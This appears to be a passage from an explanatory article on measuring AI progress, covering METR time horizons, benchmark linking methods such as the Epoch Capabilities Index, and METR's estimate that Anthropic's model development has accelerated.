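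The two sources measure different things. METR's horizon is based on a shared set of self-contained tasks that every model attempts and software can score. The company figures cover whatever work employees chose to give an agent, and that work assumed background knowledge. METR has long warned that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of a professional's everyday work, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Naam is right that people who read the chart as a measure of work inside AI companies are badly misled, but his data don't show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly.

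His claim about growth is harder to answer. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend predicted. If employees always worked ten times as fast as newcomers, the internal horizon would be shorter by a constant factor but would double just as often, so the slower growth needs another explanation. It is also surprising given the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. If OpenAI's tasks had one too, even a modest gain in ability should have quickly lengthened a horizon in that range.

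One possible explanation is that models are improving more slowly at real work than at tasks with automatic scoring. Another is that employees gave better models harder assignments. If they delegated only routine 30-minute jobs in June, but by October were also delegating ones that required difficult decisions, the success rate on 30-minute jobs could stay the same while the models improved considerably. Four months is also a short period, and OpenAI changed its methodology in the November update.

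OpenAI could separate these explanations by running its June models on a sample of October's tasks. If the old models did much worse than the new ones on those tasks, the slow growth would be partly due to harder tasks. METR could test the difference in levels by having newcomers attempt some of the company tasks, so that both horizons were based on the same kind of human time.

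## How can scores from different benchmarks be put on one scale?

METR's time horizon depends on how long a person takes to do each task, and for the longest tasks most of those times are now estimates. Linking uses the models or tasks that two benchmarks share to put their scores on one scale, so it doesn't require timing people.

The method comes from educational testing. Suppose one year's pupils average 70% on an exam, and the next year's average 60% on a new one. The new exam may be harder, or the new pupils may be weaker. Examiners can find out which by having one group of pupils take both exams. If that group also scores 10 points lower on the new exam, the new exam's difficulty explains the whole drop. They can also put some of the same questions in both exams. If both years' pupils do equally well on those questions, they are probably about equally able, and the new exam is harder.

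Agent benchmarks have overlapped in both models and tasks. Six models ran on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0, and METR's first two suites shared 155 tasks. In one respect, models are better than pupils for linking two tests, because a model retains nothing from the first test when it takes the second. Shared tasks are riskier because they can leak into training data between the two tests. Newer models would then do well on the shared tasks without being more capable, and the rest of the new suite would look harder than it is.

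### A link between two versions of Terminal-Bench

The arithmetic below uses the pass rates Terminal-Bench published for the six models, but the link is an illustration, not a published result. The table converts each pass rate into a logit, the logarithm of the odds of success.

| Model | Version 2.1 (logits) | Version 3.0 (logits) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.64 | −0.67 | 2.3 |
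| Grok 4.5 | 1.34 | −1.53 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.32 | −1.32 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.29 | −1.34 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.14 | −1.79 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.08 | −1.77 | 2.8 |

Models' scores drop by 2.3 to 2.9 logits on version 3.0, and the gap between the best and worst models roughly doubles, from 0.57 logits to 1.12. A fixed increase in difficulty would lower every model's score by about the same number of logits, so the link needs both a difficulty, for how much harder the new version is, and a slope, for how strongly its scores respond to differences between models.

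A simple way to choose the two numbers is to give the converted scores the same average and the same spread as the real ones:

logit on 3.0 = 2.07 × (logit on 2.1 − 1.98)

By this formula, a model that solves half of version 3.0 would score 1.98 logits on version 2.1, a pass rate of about 88%. Fable 5's 83.8% on version 2.1 converts to 33.3% on version 3.0, close to its actual 33.8%. A formula with a difficulty but no slope would have given 25.7%. The largest error is 3.3 points, for Grok 4.5. The match is close partly because the difficulty and slope were estimated from the same six results.

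The slope is much less certain than the difficulty. If each task counts as a single pass or fail, each logit in the table has a standard error of about 0.3, so the whole gap between the models on version 2.1 is only about two standard errors.

Faulty tasks could also make the slope look steeper. If a tenth of the tasks in version 2.1 rejected every solution, a perfect agent would score 90%. As a share of the solvable tasks, Fable 5's score would be 93% and Sonnet 5's would be 83%, a gap of 1.03 logits. The gap on version 3.0 is almost the same, so the link would hardly need a slope. The best score on version 2.1 was 87.4%, which is consistent with such a ceiling.

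The link is also unreliable for models outside the range of the shared ones, which all scored between 74% and 84% on version 2.1. For an older agent that scored 50%, the formula predicts 1.6% on version 3.0, while the same formula without a slope predicts 6.3%. A long trend line needs such conversions because it compares new models with much weaker ones, so it helps to choose shared models that differ widely in ability. Dong and colleagues needed only three shared models to link two halves of ALE-Bench, but they also had frozen anchors on every task.

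### Joining 38 benchmarks at once

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the idea from two tests to 38. Their team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model half a unit above it scores 73% if the slope is 2 and 88% if the slope is 4. A benchmark has a steep slope when its tasks are about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a small range of capability.

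A computer program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It doesn't use release dates, training budgets or human times, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The equation closely resembles those used in item response theory, which examiners use to estimate pupils' ability from their answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores instead because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question.

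The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale's zero point and unit by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The results changed very little when they anchored the scale to other benchmarks instead.

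Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about 19%. The method can work with this many missing scores as long as a chain of shared models connects the benchmarks. If a 2023 model took tests A and B, and a 2025 model took tests B and C, A can be compared with C even though no model took both. If no model connects two groups of benchmarks, there is no way to tell from the data which group is harder. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores because they connect the benchmarks poorly. Errors build up along a chain. If each of two links has an independent error of 0.3 logits, the combined error is about 0.4.

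The overlap is weakest for the newest benchmarks, on which most models score close to zero. Such scores show that a test is hard but give little information about how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating, and uses a scale with larger numbers. The paper gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives them ECI scores of 125.8 and 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 23 ECI points. This conversion gives o1 an ECI score of 141.5, close to its published score of 142.3.

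### How fast has the index risen?

To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time. The lines met in April 2024. Capability rose almost twice as fast after that date, by 0.69 units a year compared with 0.35 before. Epoch AI later found a similar increase in the ECI, of about 90%, to roughly 15 points a year, using data up to December 2025. Its September 2026 analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The leading models therefore seem to have improved at a steady pace since the increase in 2024.

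The break by itself is fairly weak evidence. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with perfectly steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

A lasting change of pace is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. A sudden improvement from a new type of model, such as the reasoning models that arrived in autumn 2024, can look like a steeper trend for some time afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore compares several trend shapes, including a straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and an exponential curve.

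Time horizons provide another check. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation. The line is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

By this formula, a gain of about 4.3 ECI points doubles the time horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.5 to 3.7 months, which agrees with the 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026. Since the formula came from METR's earlier horizons, this agreement is partly a check that the old relationship still holds. The timing of the speed-up is more independent evidence because it doesn't depend on the conversion. Kwa and colleagues also found that growth sped up in 2024, from a doubling every seven months to one every four, which is 1.75 times as fast.

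The two measures agree less well about individual models. The table compares the formula's results for five models with those from METR's first suite, the one available when Ho and colleagues wrote their paper.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
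| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

Claude Opus 4's actual time horizon was twice as long as its general capability predicted, while GPT-5's was about a quarter shorter than predicted. o3 was well ahead of Claude Opus 4 in general capability, but the two were almost level on METR's tasks. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, though the Claude results would make sense if Claude models were better at software work than at most other things.

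### Can one number describe a model?

Other results in the paper suggest the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis of almost the same data, which found that two numbers per model explained most of the variation. One was general capability, and the other was the extent to which a model was strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, which the analyst called "Claudiness".

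A single number is still a useful summary, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the method explained 81% of the variation on average. But two models with the same ECI can differ considerably as agents, and a developer can raise a model's ECI without making it a much better agent.

This matters especially for tracking agents, because most of the data come from other kinds of test. By a rough count, ten of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list require a model to act in an environment, including OSWorld, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The rest are mostly question-and-answer tests. If agents began to improve twice as fast while answers to questions improved at the old rate, the index would probably rise faster than before, but less than twice as fast.

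The mix also arbitrarily gives some skills more weight than others. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would roughly double its influence on the fit without adding any questions. The overall trend seems fairly robust to this problem. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and found growth of 0.43 to 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. However, random removal can't correct a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as having too many tasks that a program can score.

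Many of the scores also come from outside sources that used different harnesses and settings. When a model had several scores on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues took the highest. They left out agents built specifically for one benchmark, which makes the comparison between models fairer, but the remaining scores still depend partly on the harness.

### Do developers choose flattering benchmarks?

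A developer can publish only the results that make its model look good. The fit ignores missing scores, so it treats a skipped test and a hidden bad result the same way.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether benchmark-specific training had distorted the scale. They classed a benchmark as "optimised for" if a leading developer had ever published its own model's score on it, then estimated capabilities separately from nine such benchmarks and ten others. The first group gave estimates only 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of a similar size. This is some reassurance that such training hasn't distorted the whole scale, but it doesn't rule out an effect, and it doesn't address missing results.

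### Old scores change when new data arrive

Ho and colleagues estimate model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, whereas METR fits each model separately. A new result can therefore change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which changes the estimated capability of every model tested on it.

Ho and colleagues left models from before 2023 out of their main analysis. When they added about 100 older scores, GPT-5's capability fell only slightly, from 2.65 to 2.61, and GPT-4's rose from 1.60 to 1.62, which narrowed the gap between them by about 6%. But the average rate of progress fell from 0.55 units a year to 0.42, mainly because the longer period included slower years. A quoted ECI trend should therefore include the date of the data and the period it covers, and both ends of the trend should come from the same fit.

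Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, averaging scores on a chosen list of tests. The index is easy to understand, and adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the others. But the company changes the list between versions, and it announced version 4.3 in September 2026. A new list can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. For example, GPT-5.5's score in the company's coding index changed when DeepSWE replaced SWE-bench Pro.

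An average also requires every model to take every test. To extend a trend across versions of the list, the company would have to rerun old models on the new list or link the two versions. The ECI can add a new benchmark once a few models with known capabilities have taken it, using their scores to estimate its difficulty. This makes the ECI better for following progress over several years, while the average is better for comparing current models under the same conditions.

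### What can depend on an index like this

In November 2026, METR used an index of this kind to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, after spending about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Their progress was measured on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

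The choice of anchor doesn't affect this ratio, because changing the zero point or unit scales both rates by the same factor. But the ratio is meaningful only if a one-point gain in 2026 represents as much improvement as one in 2024. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, it could also overestimate the gains of models that do well on them.

METR's conclusion is more cautious than the statistical interval. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but says the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons why 1.9 might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, on which models may have improved more than on other work, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The choice of baseline can matter a lot.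 Ho and colleagues found that progress was almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before it, so a later speed-up would look almost twice as large if it were measured only against the earlier period.

The ECI for leading models shows no similar acceleration. If their progress had also sped up 1.9 times in October 2025, from 15 points a year to 28.5, their average since September 2024 would be about 21 points a year instead of 14. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the AECI covers only Anthropic and includes models the company hasn't released, three of which it finished training between July and October 2026. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's public models alone could support a different account, a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published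 with Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. People outside the company can't test those models, so they can't check the data that raised the estimate.

The index also can't show what caused the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. Employees in informal polls said that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought a one-off increase in model size was a more plausible explanation for an earlier jump than a large gain in researchers' productivity. He also suggested that models might be learning general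 skills as agents, which would speed up progress on agent benchmarks in particular.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could give others "a road map" for going faster.

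The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for how much AI speeds up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

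Fitting the AECI separately to agent benchmarks and to other tests would help interpret the 1.9 figure. A similar speedup in both groups would strengthen the case for a general acceleration, whereas a speedup in the agent scores alone would suggest that the figure mainly describes faster progress on checkable agent tasks.
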